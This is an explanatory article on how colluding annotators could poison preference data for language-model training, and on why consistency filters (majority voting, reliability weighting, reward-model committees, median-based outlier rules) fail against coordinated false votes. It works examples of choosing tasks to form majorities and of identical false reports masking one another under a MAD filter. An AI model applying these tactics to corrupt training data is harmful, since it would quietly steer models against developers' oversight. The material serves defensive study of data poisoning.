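# Coordinated poisoning of preference data and the filters that trust consistency

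## What is preference data, and why is it filtered for consistency?

Preference data are records of people's judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, collect many of these judgements and train their models to produce the kind of answer people chose. Because the judgements are messy, developers often clean them first, commonly by keeping those that agree with one another and dropping the rest. This can keep false judgements that people agreed on in advance and remove correct ones that few others share.

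### From votes to a trained model

A comparison is one prompt with two answers, and a vote is one annotator's judgement of it. Most annotators are paid contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 of them to rank between four and nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, a model that preceded ChatGPT. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, so misreading one prompt could put the same mistake into the data many times.

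Later projects are much larger. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA with over 40,000 comparisons, three to five annotators on each, and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Companies have kept using human raters as models have improved. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real users' prompts, and Anthropic confirmed to the same outlet that it also uses human review.

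To get from votes to something a computer can optimize, developers usually assume that every answer has a hidden quality score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other. This is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, which add up to 10.11. Dividing 7.39 by 10.11 gives about 0.73, so about 73 annotators in 100 should choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same result, since only the difference between the scores matters.

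A reward model is a language model that developers have altered to output one such score for any prompt and answer. They train it on comparisons by minimizing the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 for a vote for A and 1.31 for a vote for B. Developers then use the reward model's scores as the reward in a round of reinforcement learning. The language model produces answers, and training shifts it towards the ones that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

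Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, trains the language model on the comparisons directly. For a prompt x with chosen answer w and rejected answer l, the loss is

−log σ( β · ( log( π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) ) − log( π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x) ) ) )

Here π(w|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the chosen answer, π_ref is the same probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β controls how close the trained model must stay to that copy. Training should raise the chosen answer's probability, relative to its starting value, by more than it raises the rejected answer's.

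Under both losses, a comparison pulls hardest on the model when the model currently ranks the two answers the other way round. In the reward-model example, a vote for B pulls on the scores 2.7 times as hard as a vote for A. This helps when the surprising vote corrects a mistake by the model. But a surprising vote that is mistaken or deliberately false, as in poisoning, pulls just as hard, which is one reason to clean the data before training.

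### How often annotators agree

Human labelers often disagree about which of two model outputs is better. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, which Ouyang and colleagues hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so higher agreement may not mean greater competence. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), from an earlier OpenAI project, reported about 72% agreement, where random voting would give 50%. The researchers on that project agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons, and about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed.

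Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, a paper on reward models, puts the usual rate of agreement between annotators at 60% to 75% and infers that at least 25% of the labels are noise. That doesn't follow, because when two annotators disagree about a question with one right answer, only one of them is wrong. If each errs independently at the same rate, 75% agreement implies an error rate of about 15%, and 60% agreement implies about 28%. If annotators make the same mistakes, the error rate could be far higher without lowering agreement. *TaP* (2025) found agreement near 80% among people on 300 sampled prompts and above 90% among language models doing the same task, but the models may agree partly because they share errors.

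Some of the disagreement between annotators arises because each person's own judgments vary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants use stored information about a user, ten participants judged 75 comparisons again after three days. They picked the same side 68.0% of the time, and only 58.6% of the time where they had first called one answer "slightly better". The sample is small, but there is little reason to expect different people to agree much more often than this on close calls.

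Given noise on this scale, looking for agreement is sensible. Taking the most common label from three annotators in the summarization project raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. To illustrate why, if annotators are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time. Leaving out workers with poor agreement rates did not help in that project, so the case for discarding people was already weaker than the case for pooling their labels. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, add that ordinary DPO treats a 3-to-2 vote exactly like a 5-to-0 vote, so the model fits contested comparisons with unjustified confidence. They would give more weight to comparisons on which reliable annotators agree.

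A consistency filter is any rule that keeps preference data, or gives them more weight, because they agree with other data, with themselves or with a fitted model. Wang and colleagues, for example, keep the three annotations that agree most and discard the comparison if even those three lie far apart, reasoning that the task was too subjective or that an annotator missed something. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the predecessor of their dataset, also removed annotators who consistently had low agreement with others. High agreement in a finished dataset is therefore partly a result of the filtering. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and they name the filtering as one of the causes.

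All of this depends on raters making independent errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain this condition in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* while discussing raters under stress. Independent errors centred on a stable preference average out as votes accumulate, but a persistent bias in one direction remains however many votes a developer collects. Their claim that stress causes such a bias is so far only a hypothesis. The statistical point holds whatever the cause, and colluders can create such a bias deliberately.

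### Error, honest disagreement and coordinated falsehood

Random error covers slips of attention, misread instructions and votes from people with no real opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that disagreement is mostly random error when annotators share an understanding of what they are judging, hold stable views about it, and use an interface that records those views accurately. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet these conditions, but questions about values often do not.

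Honest disagreement is disagreement between people who have paid attention. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls it "signal", meaning disagreement that comes from beliefs and experience, and calls the rest noise. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual votes behind two datasets and found that annotators diverged on 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. They read a sample of the disagreements and traced most of them to things like length, technical level or a vague prompt. But 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 involved mistakes in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently. These disagreements include honest corrections, which are true votes that contradict most of the votes or predictions a filter compares them with.

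Coordinated falsehood comes from colluders, which are annotators or accounts that submit false votes according to a shared plan. One person may run all the accounts. These votes don't fit neatly into the usual classifications of disagreement. For example, *Beyond Consensus* (2026) traces disagreement to the data, the task or the annotator, and separates random variation from systematic variation that a model could learn. Coordinated false votes hide the true label, as noise does, but they are systematic, so a developer who treats all systematic variation as signal would keep them.

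Consider an invented case. The prompt asks how to stop a nosebleed. Answer A advises tilting the head back, which is popular and wrong. Answer B advises leaning forward and pinching the soft part of the nose, which is correct. Four annotators vote for A and a nurse votes for B. The same row of votes could have arisen in other ways:

| How the votes came about | Votes | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
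| On some other question, where A is right, the fifth annotator misreads the prompt | A A A A B | A |
| Four annotators share a misconception and the fifth is a nurse | A A A A B | B |
| Four accounts follow a common plan and the fifth annotator is honest | A A A A B | B |

If four in five votes favor answer A over answer B, a majority rule always picks A, and a reward model that fits the votes perfectly scores A higher by log 4, or about 1.39. Rafailov and colleagues remark that nobody wants a model to assert a misconception in half its answers because half of people believe it. Votes alone do not contain the information needed to prevent that.

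Checking an annotator's whole voting history instead of single rows helps less than one would expect. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested methods for catching spammers, people who answer carelessly to collect the fee, and found that most spammers had the same distribution of answers as real annotators, even though spammers aren't trying to blend in. The minority who stood out tended to give fixed answers, so they were less random than honest annotators.

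### What an attacker might control

The simplest attack is to flip existing votes. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) models an attacker who can reverse up to K labels in a finished dataset and picks the ones that push training towards a chosen target. Because these flips are chosen for their effect, they can do more damage than the same number of random mistakes. Where several people vote on each comparison, the number of flipped votes needed to change the result depends on the margin, with three needed to overturn a 5-to-0 result but only one for a 3-to-2 result.

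An attacker might instead add new comparisons, writing the prompt, both answers and the vote. This lets the attacker choose a subject on which nobody else has voted, but it requires a way to get data into the dataset, such as a feedback channel open to users or a public dataset that developers reuse.

One person who controls several accounts can make their own dishonest answers look like a consensus. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts for Outlier, an annotation company that is part of Scale AI. One operator told the undercover reporters that he got ten false accounts a day, and another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his. These claims come from fraudsters and may be unreliable; a third took 100 dollars for an account and never delivered it. The motive was also access to higher wages, not influence over a model. Still, the claims suggest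 that one person can run dozens of accounts and that platforms catch some of them.

Finally, an attacker may be able to choose what to label. The dashboard Cox describes lets OpenAI's reviewers choose their tasks. This could matter more than it seems, as we can see with an illustrative pool of annotators.

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 comparisons, five different annotators vote on each one. There are 200 annotators, and each casts 250 votes, for a total of 50,000. The pool's size is realistic, since MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators on each. Eight of the 200 annotators are colluders. They cast 2,000 votes, so the contamination rate, the share of the data that the attacker controls, is 4% before any filtering.

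If the developer assigns work at random, at least one colluder votes on roughly 1,860 comparisons, but three or more vote on only about four. The colluders can tip close votes on the others, but they almost never form a majority by themselves. If they can choose their work and no quota limits them, they can cast all five votes on each of 400 comparisons, or three votes on each of 666. The second option gives them a majority on nearly 7% of the comparisons, instead of 0.04% under random assignment, with the same 4% of votes.

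## Which consistency filters are used, and what does each one trust?

Whether a bloc of false votes reaches the training data depends on what the developer's filter checks each vote against. Some filters check it against the same annotator's other votes. Others use other annotators' votes on the same comparison, or scores from reward models and language models acting as judges. Agreement is evidence that a vote is correct only if mistakes usually show up as disagreement, and the reasons to expect this differ between kinds of filter.

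### The annotator's own votes

The simplest check is to show someone the same comparison twice. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants stuck to 34 of their 46 "much better" votes (73.9%) and 17 of their 29 "slightly better" votes (58.6%), so the researchers tested their models only on "much better" comparisons. With so few votes, the difference could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers also applied this rule to votes from 87 people, though only ten took the retest.

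Ghafouri and colleagues propose scoring each annotator with such checks. Temporal consistency is the share of repeated items on which the annotator gives the same answer. Framing consistency is the same share for items reworded without changing their meaning, and order consistency is the share for answer pairs shown in reverse order. Cross-item consistency is the correlation between responses to different items about the same underlying value. A developer could take a weighted average of the four, or take the lowest so that one failure disqualifies the annotator, and then multiply that annotator's part of the training loss by the result.

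Ghafouri and colleagues found some annotator behavior that is hard to interpret as opinion. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 out of 100 for harm, and a reworded version 0. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, flipped the majority's classification of 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average, so this filter shifts the overall ratings as well as reducing noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether it would produce better reward models.

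These checks assume that real judgements are stable and careless ones are not. That seems reasonable for finding carelessness, but stability has little to do with being right. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" would pass even if everyone else understood the word differently. So would someone with a settled misconception, or someone voting from a script. The checks are also hard to apply in practice, because few preference datasets show the same item to the same person twice.

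Transitivity checks don't need repeated judgements of the same pair. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, they should prefer A to C, so a vote for C over A creates a cycle. Researchers have mainly applied these checks to judgements by language models. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) treats each answer as a point and each judgement as an arrow, and argues that arrows in many cycles are more likely to be wrong. It aims to keep the largest set of arrows that contains no cycle. *ELSPR* (2025) describes a similar filter, which keeps only the training data that fit the repaired ordering. According to *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (2024), removing cycles improved response selection, model ranking and instruction tuning, which suggests that most cycles are noise.

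Checking for transitivity can expose scattered mistakes, but it can't detect errors that form a consistent ranking. Suppose the true order is A, B, C and an annotator votes on all three pairs. A single wrong vote creates a cycle only if it is the vote between A and C. A mistake on either of the other pairs produces a different but consistent order. Reversing all three votes also produces a consistent order, with the worst answer ranked first.

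### Other annotators' votes

Comparing people with each other is the more common approach. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA collected three to five votes per comparison on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The developers kept the three most similar votes and dropped the comparison if those spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of the comparisons. For example, votes of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points, so they would drop that comparison. They averaged and rounded the votes for the rest, and left out another 22% of comparisons because the result was zero.

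Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.489 for the raw votes to 0.843 after the first step and 0.878 after the second. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues conclude that removing outliers is an effective way to improve agreement. That is true but not very informative, because keeping only the most similar votes raises agreement even when the votes are random. Five coin tosses, for example, always include at least three that match, so keeping the three most similar would give perfect agreement.

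HelpSteer3-Preference uses the same rule, but Wang and colleagues also removed any comparison if even one annotator chose "Neither response is valid", so each annotator had a veto regardless of what the others thought.

Other projects require much more agreement. *HPSv3* (2025), on preferences between generated images, reports collecting 9 to 19 votes per pair and training only on pairs with an "inter-annotator confidence level" above 95%. If that means the share of votes for the winning image, one dissenter is enough to exclude a pair even with 19 annotators, since 18 out of 19 is 94.7%. Annotators first had to match professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, which provided some check on their competence from outside the pool.

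*Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) applied a consensus rule to its test set, which evaluates reward models on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students in computer science labelled every item. The team discarded 23% of the samples because the written criteria for judging them were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the three students could not agree on a preference. That left 3,725 comparisons. Explicit criteria probably made some disagreements easier to settle, but three students from one field may overlook the same things. Because the contested items were removed, the test cannot measure how a reward model handles them.

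All of these rules need annotators to err independently, so that the odd vote out is probably the mistake.

### Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

Simple vote counts give every annotator equal weight, even though some are better than others. Huang and colleagues try to fix this with Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), a July 2026 method that estimates each annotator's accuracy without knowing any of the right answers. It builds on a statistical technique that Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

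The first step is to reduce each vote to one of three labels: A is better, B is better, or a tie. Each annotator j has a confusion matrix, a three-by-three table in which the entry C_j(t, k) is the probability that j votes k when the true label is t. A perfect annotator has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Someone who avoids taking sides has large entries in the column for ties. The probability of all the votes on one comparison is then

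P(votes) = Σ_t π(t) · Π_j C_j(t, v_j)

where π(t) is how common the true label t is across the dataset and v_j is the vote that j cast. Multiplying the annotators' probabilities together is valid only if their errors are independent. Once the true label is fixed, one person's vote must carry no further information about another's.

Since the developer knows neither the true labels nor the matrices, the algorithm estimates them in turn. Implementations of Dawid-Skene usually start from the majority label. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

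1. Given the current matrices, it computes how probable each true label is for every comparison.
2. Given those probabilities, it updates each matrix by counting how often the annotator voted k where the true label was probably t.

Each round fits the votes at least as well as the last, but the process can converge on a solution that is not the best.

Suppose three annotators have estimated accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, ties are ignored, and both answers are equally likely to be better before the votes are counted. The first annotator votes for A and the other two vote for B. The odds in favor of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)² = 4, so the method gives A an 80% probability of being better. The trusted annotator outweighs the two weaker ones, which is what a developer would want if the estimated accuracies are right.

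The reliability score q_j is the average of the three diagonal entries in annotator j's matrix. Anyone who votes without regard to the truth should score about 0.33. On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, the mean was 0.646 and most scores lay between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that scores below 0.4 came mainly from people who had labelled very few comparisons, so a score that low may only reflect too little data.

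RGPO uses the scores a second time to decide how hard the model should train on each comparison. It sets ties aside and computes P, the share of the remaining votes that favor A, with each vote counting in proportion to the annotator's reliability score. The consistency s is 1 minus the entropy of that split, where entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 for a unanimous one:

s = 1 + P·log₂P + (1 − P)·log₂(1 − P)

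A final formula, ½(tanh(s/λ) + 1), converts s into a weight, and the DPO loss for the comparison is multiplied by it. The constant λ controls how steeply the weight rises with s. With five equally reliable annotators and the default λ of 1, the formula gives:

| Votes | Consistency s | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| 5 to 0 | 1.00 | 0.88 |

A unanimous comparison therefore counts about 1.7 times as much as a narrowly split one. Huang and colleagues also mention normalizing the output to run from 0 to 1, which could increase the contrast.

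They tested RGPO on two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by measuring how often the models' answers beat those of older versions of GPT-4. These are the results when they added it to DPO:

| Data and model | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama | 35.55% → 38.30% | 43.7% → 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Qwen | 50.82% → 51.95% | 78.2% → 77.1% |
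| HelpSteer2, Llama | 28.78% → 31.82% | 35.0% → 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen | 44.34% → 46.42% | 74.8% → 76.9% |

The gains are mostly modest, but they were larger with SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no frozen reference model. On HelpSteer2, RGPO raised the uncorrected AlpacaEval win rate of Llama trained with SimPO from 12.31% to 25.60%, but the same model had scored 31.61% before any of this training.

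Most of the benefit seems to come from choosing labels and dropping comparisons, with the weights adding less. Llama's corrected win rate on MultiPref was 35.77% without the reliability estimates, barely above plain DPO, and 37.48% without the consistency weights. The estimates also left fewer comparisons to train on, because training excludes ties and the estimates produced more of them. Ties rose from 12.27% under a simple vote to 29.03% on MultiPref, and from 11.71% to 31.90% on HelpSteer2. Huang and colleagues regard the extra ties as ambiguous cases that a simple vote had forced into a decision. Some could equally be cases where a minority was right.

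The evidence that RGPO picks out the right comparisons is weaker than it looks. The RGPO paper compares it with a filter that drops votes annotators had marked as unsure or guesses, and RGPO did better on every measure. But that filter removed only about 4% of the votes, while RGPO left about 19% fewer comparisons to train on than the simple vote did, so the two filters differ in how much they remove as well as in what they remove. The paper also presents a cut of about 19% in training time as a benefit of cleaner data, but training on 19% fewer comparisons should save almost exactly that much time.

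HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities, so Huang and colleagues assigned reliability scores to each vote's position in the list instead. This gave six "annotators", each combining the work of many people. The researchers found systematic differences between the positions, and the method still helped, but scores of this kind cannot identify an unreliable person or group of people.

Huang and colleagues mention adversarial labels as one reason to estimate reliability, but none of their experiments includes adversarial annotators. Their gains come from handling ordinary disagreement in existing datasets. The appendices cover training settings, speed, the choice of λ and sample comparisons.

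More fundamentally, the Dawid-Skene model cannot tell from the votes alone whether a pool of annotators is mostly right or mostly wrong. If you reverse every true label and adjust every annotator's matrix to match, the model fits the votes equally well. Starting from the majority label assumes that the pool is mostly right. The model then treats agreement as accuracy because, if errors are independent, only the true label can make annotators agree beyond chance. Colluders can also agree because they share a plan, which the model does not represent separately from the true label.

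### Scores from reward models and language-model judges

A developer with only one vote per comparison can check that vote against a model instead. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They applied each method to four public datasets, trained Llama3-8B on the cleaned data with DPO, and scored the trained model's answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. They also had GPT-4o compare these answers with those of a model trained on the original data.

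Reward-gap filtering trains reward models on the dataset it is meant to clean. For each comparison, the gap is r(chosen) − r(rejected), so a negative gap means the model scored the rejected answer higher. Yeh and Li averaged the gaps from eight models that differed only in their random seeds, then removed or flipped the comparisons with the lowest averages. They tried cutoffs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% and reported the best result. The method assumes that correct votes form a pattern a model can learn, while mistakes are too scattered to learn. Averaging reduces random variation between training runs, but all eight models learn from the same votes and will pick up any systematic error in them.

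Committee voting uses reward models that other developers have trained. Yeh and Li took six high-scoring ones from RewardBench, a public leaderboard. A model votes against a label if it scores the rejected answer above the chosen one. One version of the filter acts when all six models vote against the label, and another acts when at least four do. In a third approach, a single language model (GPT-4o in their study) scores both answers, and the filter acts if its scores contradict the annotator's choice.

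The table gives the average reward of the trained model's answers. Scores are comparable within a column only.

| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| All six models, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
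| Majority of six, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the data that a majority of the committee opposed worked best overall, with the highest average reward on all four datasets. In GPT-4o's comparisons, the resulting models won or tied 65% to 77% of the time, but because ties count as successes, the break-even point is above 50%. The advantage mostly carried over to other base models and training algorithms. One exception was an algorithm called CPO, under which the same cleaning cut the average reward on HelpSteer2 from 6.92 to 4.31.

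Flipping the flagged labels was usually worse than removing the comparisons, and on two datasets it was much worse than leaving the data alone. If the committee had mainly found reversed labels, flipping them should have helped. Yeh and Li read 50 of the comparisons it flagged in HelpSteer2 and found many poor prompts, such as bare greetings and vague questions, where neither answer was much good. So at least part of the benefit of removal comes from discarding bad prompts. They also acknowledge that some of the flagged labels were correct, which means removal discards some true votes too.

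The row for unanimous opposition is puzzling. This filter removes only the comparisons that all six models oppose, a subset of what the most successful filter, majority opposition, removes. But on PKU-SafeRLHF it halved the reward, while majority opposition improved it. The comparisons that a majority opposed but not all six did may have lowered the reward when they were left in. Variation between training runs seems at least as likely, and would be a reason not to read much into the smaller differences in the table.

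Yeh and Li acknowledge that no dataset in the benchmark records which labels are wrong, so they cannot measure a filter's recall (the share of bad labels it catches) or its false-positive rate (the share of good labels it flags). Both matter more for poisoning than average reward does. A filter could raise the average while letting through every false vote on one narrow subject.

The scoring also resembles the filtering, because a committee of reward models selects data that reward models rate highly, and another reward model then grades the outcome. Yeh and Li repeated the grading with two other reward models and found broadly the same ranking, but this is only slightly reassuring because one of the two comes from the same series as a committee member. They also checked GPT-4o against human judgement on 50 examples and found strong agreement, which is better evidence.

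The committee members may also be too similar. Three of the six have the same base model, Gemma-2-27B, so those three need only one more vote to remove a comparison. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had trained on very similar data.

Liu and colleagues started with 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set under a strict protocol, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and run the code for programming questions. Language models labelled more data using those checked examples as a guide. In the second stage, reward models and language models screened tens of millions of comparisons with no further human involvement. If a reward model from the first stage was confident enough in a comparison's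 existing label, the comparison stayed in the dataset without further checks. The second stage therefore depends on how well a relatively small amount of careful checking generalizes, including to subjects the checkers never saw.

### How independent are the errors?

For language-model judges, researchers have measured this directly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, ran a bank of ten judges, made from five open models with two prompt styles each, on comparisons with trusted labels. They then calculated how strongly the judges' errors were correlated. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would carry the same amount of information is roughly

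n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The measured correlation between the ten judges' errors was ρ ≈ 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. A 10-to-0 vote is therefore much weaker evidence than it appears. This figure describes statistical uncertainty, though, and doesn't mean that a panel of three or four would be just as accurate. The formula also applies to people. For example, five annotators whose errors correlate at 0.2 would be worth about 2.8 independent ones.

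Better judges still made correlated errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate on the same benchmark, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent.

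Mixing developers may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company. Adding weaker open models to the leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was still slightly less accurate (91.5%) than that of the three leading models alone (93.3%), so adding more independent judges helps only if they are reasonably good.

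A developer cannot measure any of this from votes alone, because shared errors look the same as shared correct answers without trusted labels. Even with trusted labels, the average correlation can mislead. Hossain and colleagues found that when errors are concentrated in a small group of judges, the average can fall while majority decisions become less reliable. A few colluding accounts in a large pool of honest annotators would be such a group.

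## How many colluders can a filter withstand before it fails?

A filter that only compares reports with one another can, at best, withstand just under half of them being false, and it can fail when far fewer are. False reports can distort the standard the filter uses to recognize outliers. Colluders who choose which comparisons to vote on can also outnumber the honest annotators on some of them, even while making up a tiny share of the pool.

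### The breakdown point

Robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are wrong, measures this tolerance with the breakdown point. The statistician Frank Hampel introduced the idea in a 1968 thesis, and Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, brought it into the journals. That definition concerned very large samples. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, credit the usual version for finite datasets to a 1983 paper by Donoho and Huber. Take n numbers and let an attacker replace k of them with anything at all. The breakdown point of an estimate T is

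(1/n) × the smallest k for which sup |T(corrupted) − T(original)| = ∞

where "sup" stands for the largest change the attacker can cause.

A single corrupted value is enough to make the mean fail. Raising one of n numbers by some amount raises the mean by that amount divided by n, and an attacker can raise the number without limit. The mean therefore has a breakdown point of 1/n, which is close to zero in a large dataset.

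The median does much better. Suppose there are five numbers and the attacker replaces two. Three honest numbers remain, so the median can't fall outside their range. If the attacker replaces three numbers with a million, the median is a million. The breakdown point is 3/5 for five numbers and 6/11 for eleven, and it approaches one half as the list grows. Some texts instead use the largest share of replaced numbers that an estimate survives, a difference of one number. *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003), a set of lecture notes, uses this definition and so gives the mean a breakdown point of 0.

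No estimate can tolerate substantially more false reports than the median can, as long as adding a number to every report adds the same number to the estimate. If the reports are 70, 71, 72, 90, 91 and 92, either the high three or the low three might be false. A rule that tolerated half its data being false would have to give an answer near 71 in the first case and near 91 in the second, but the reports are identical in both cases, so the rule must give the same answer. The attacker can widen the gap between the two groups until no single answer is close to both.

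Davies and Gather point out that an analyst who already knows the range of possible values can get around this limit and build an estimate with a breakdown point of 1. This guarantee is weak, because any estimate confined to a fixed range can't move arbitrarily far. For example, an average of votes between −3 and 3 stays in that range even if every vote is false.

For preference data, it is more useful to count the votes needed to reverse a decision. If a share p of the votes favors the better answer, an attacker has to flip slightly more than p − ½ of all the votes, which is just over 30% for an 80–20 split but just over 2% for a 52–48 split.

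### Bias below the breakdown point

An estimate below its breakdown point can still be badly wrong. Suppose honest reports follow a bell curve and colluders place a share ε of all reports far above it. Half of all reports must lie below the median, and all of those are honest, so the median sits where a share 0.5/(1 − ε) of the honest reports lie below it:

| Share of false reports | Honest reports below the median | Bias, in standard deviations of the honest reports |
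|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 63% | 0.32 |
| 40% | 83% | 0.97 |
| 45% | 91% | 1.34 |

Collecting more reports at the same contamination rate doesn't reduce the bias. With 10,000 honest reports, the random error of the median would be about 0.01 standard deviations, but a 20% bloc would still shift it by 0.32. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, calls the breakdown point "a very rough notion" because it takes no account of how the data are distributed. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, gives the rule of thumb that a straight-line estimate of the bias is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and usable somewhat beyond half of it. For the median, the bias therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of colluders at first and then accelerates.

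### Masking and swamping

A filter usually estimates what counts as unusual from the same data that the attacker has corrupted. Grouped outliers can then hide one another (masking) or make good data look like outliers (swamping).

Masking is easiest to see in a filter that drops every report more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. Suppose a share ε of the reports sits at a distance L from all the others. The mean moves by εL and the standard deviation becomes L√(ε(1 − ε)), so each false report lies

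√((1 − ε)/ε)

standard deviations from the mean. The distance L has cancelled out. At 5% contamination the result is 4.4, and the filter removes the false reports. At 14% it is just under 2.5, and the filter keeps them however extreme they are. Hampel recalls that some rejection rules had performed unexpectedly badly in practice and that their breakdown points explained why, a result published in *The Breakdown Points of the Mean Combined with Some Rejection Rules* (1985).

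A common remedy is to replace the mean with the median and the standard deviation with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the reports from their median. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it estimate the standard deviation when the data are normally distributed. Both the median and the MAD stay bounded even if almost half of the data become arbitrarily large.

Suppose six honest evaluators report scores of 69, 70, 71, 72, 73 and 74, with a mean of 71.5, and five colluders all report 75. The median of the eleven reports is 74. The distances from it, in order, are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the MAD is 1. A filter that removes reports more than 2.5 × 1.4826 × MAD, or about 3.7 points, from the median discards 69 and 70 but keeps all five false reports. The share of false reports rises from 45% to 56%, and the mean rises from 73.1 to 73.9, farther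 from the honest mean of 71.5.

The colluders did this by agreeing with each other exactly. Five identical reports close to the median shrink the MAD, which makes the honest spread look suspicious. Changing the number and position of the false reports changes how the filter fails:

| False reports | Median | MAD | Cut-off distance | Filter removes | Mean afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 92 | 72 | 2 | 7.4 | the false report | 71.5 |
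| Five at 75 | 74 | 1 | 3.7 | 69 and 70 | 73.9 |
| Five at 92 | 74 | 5 | 18.5 | nothing | 80.8 |
| Five at 100 | 74 | 5 | 18.5 | all five false reports | 71.5 |

A single report of 92 stands out, but five of them raise the median absolute deviation (MAD) enough to hide one another, and the mean ends up more than six points above the highest honest report. The filter catches the colluders only when they push their reports too far. In every row, the proportion of colluders is below the median's breakdown point of 6/11, so the damage they can do is limited, but it can still be large.

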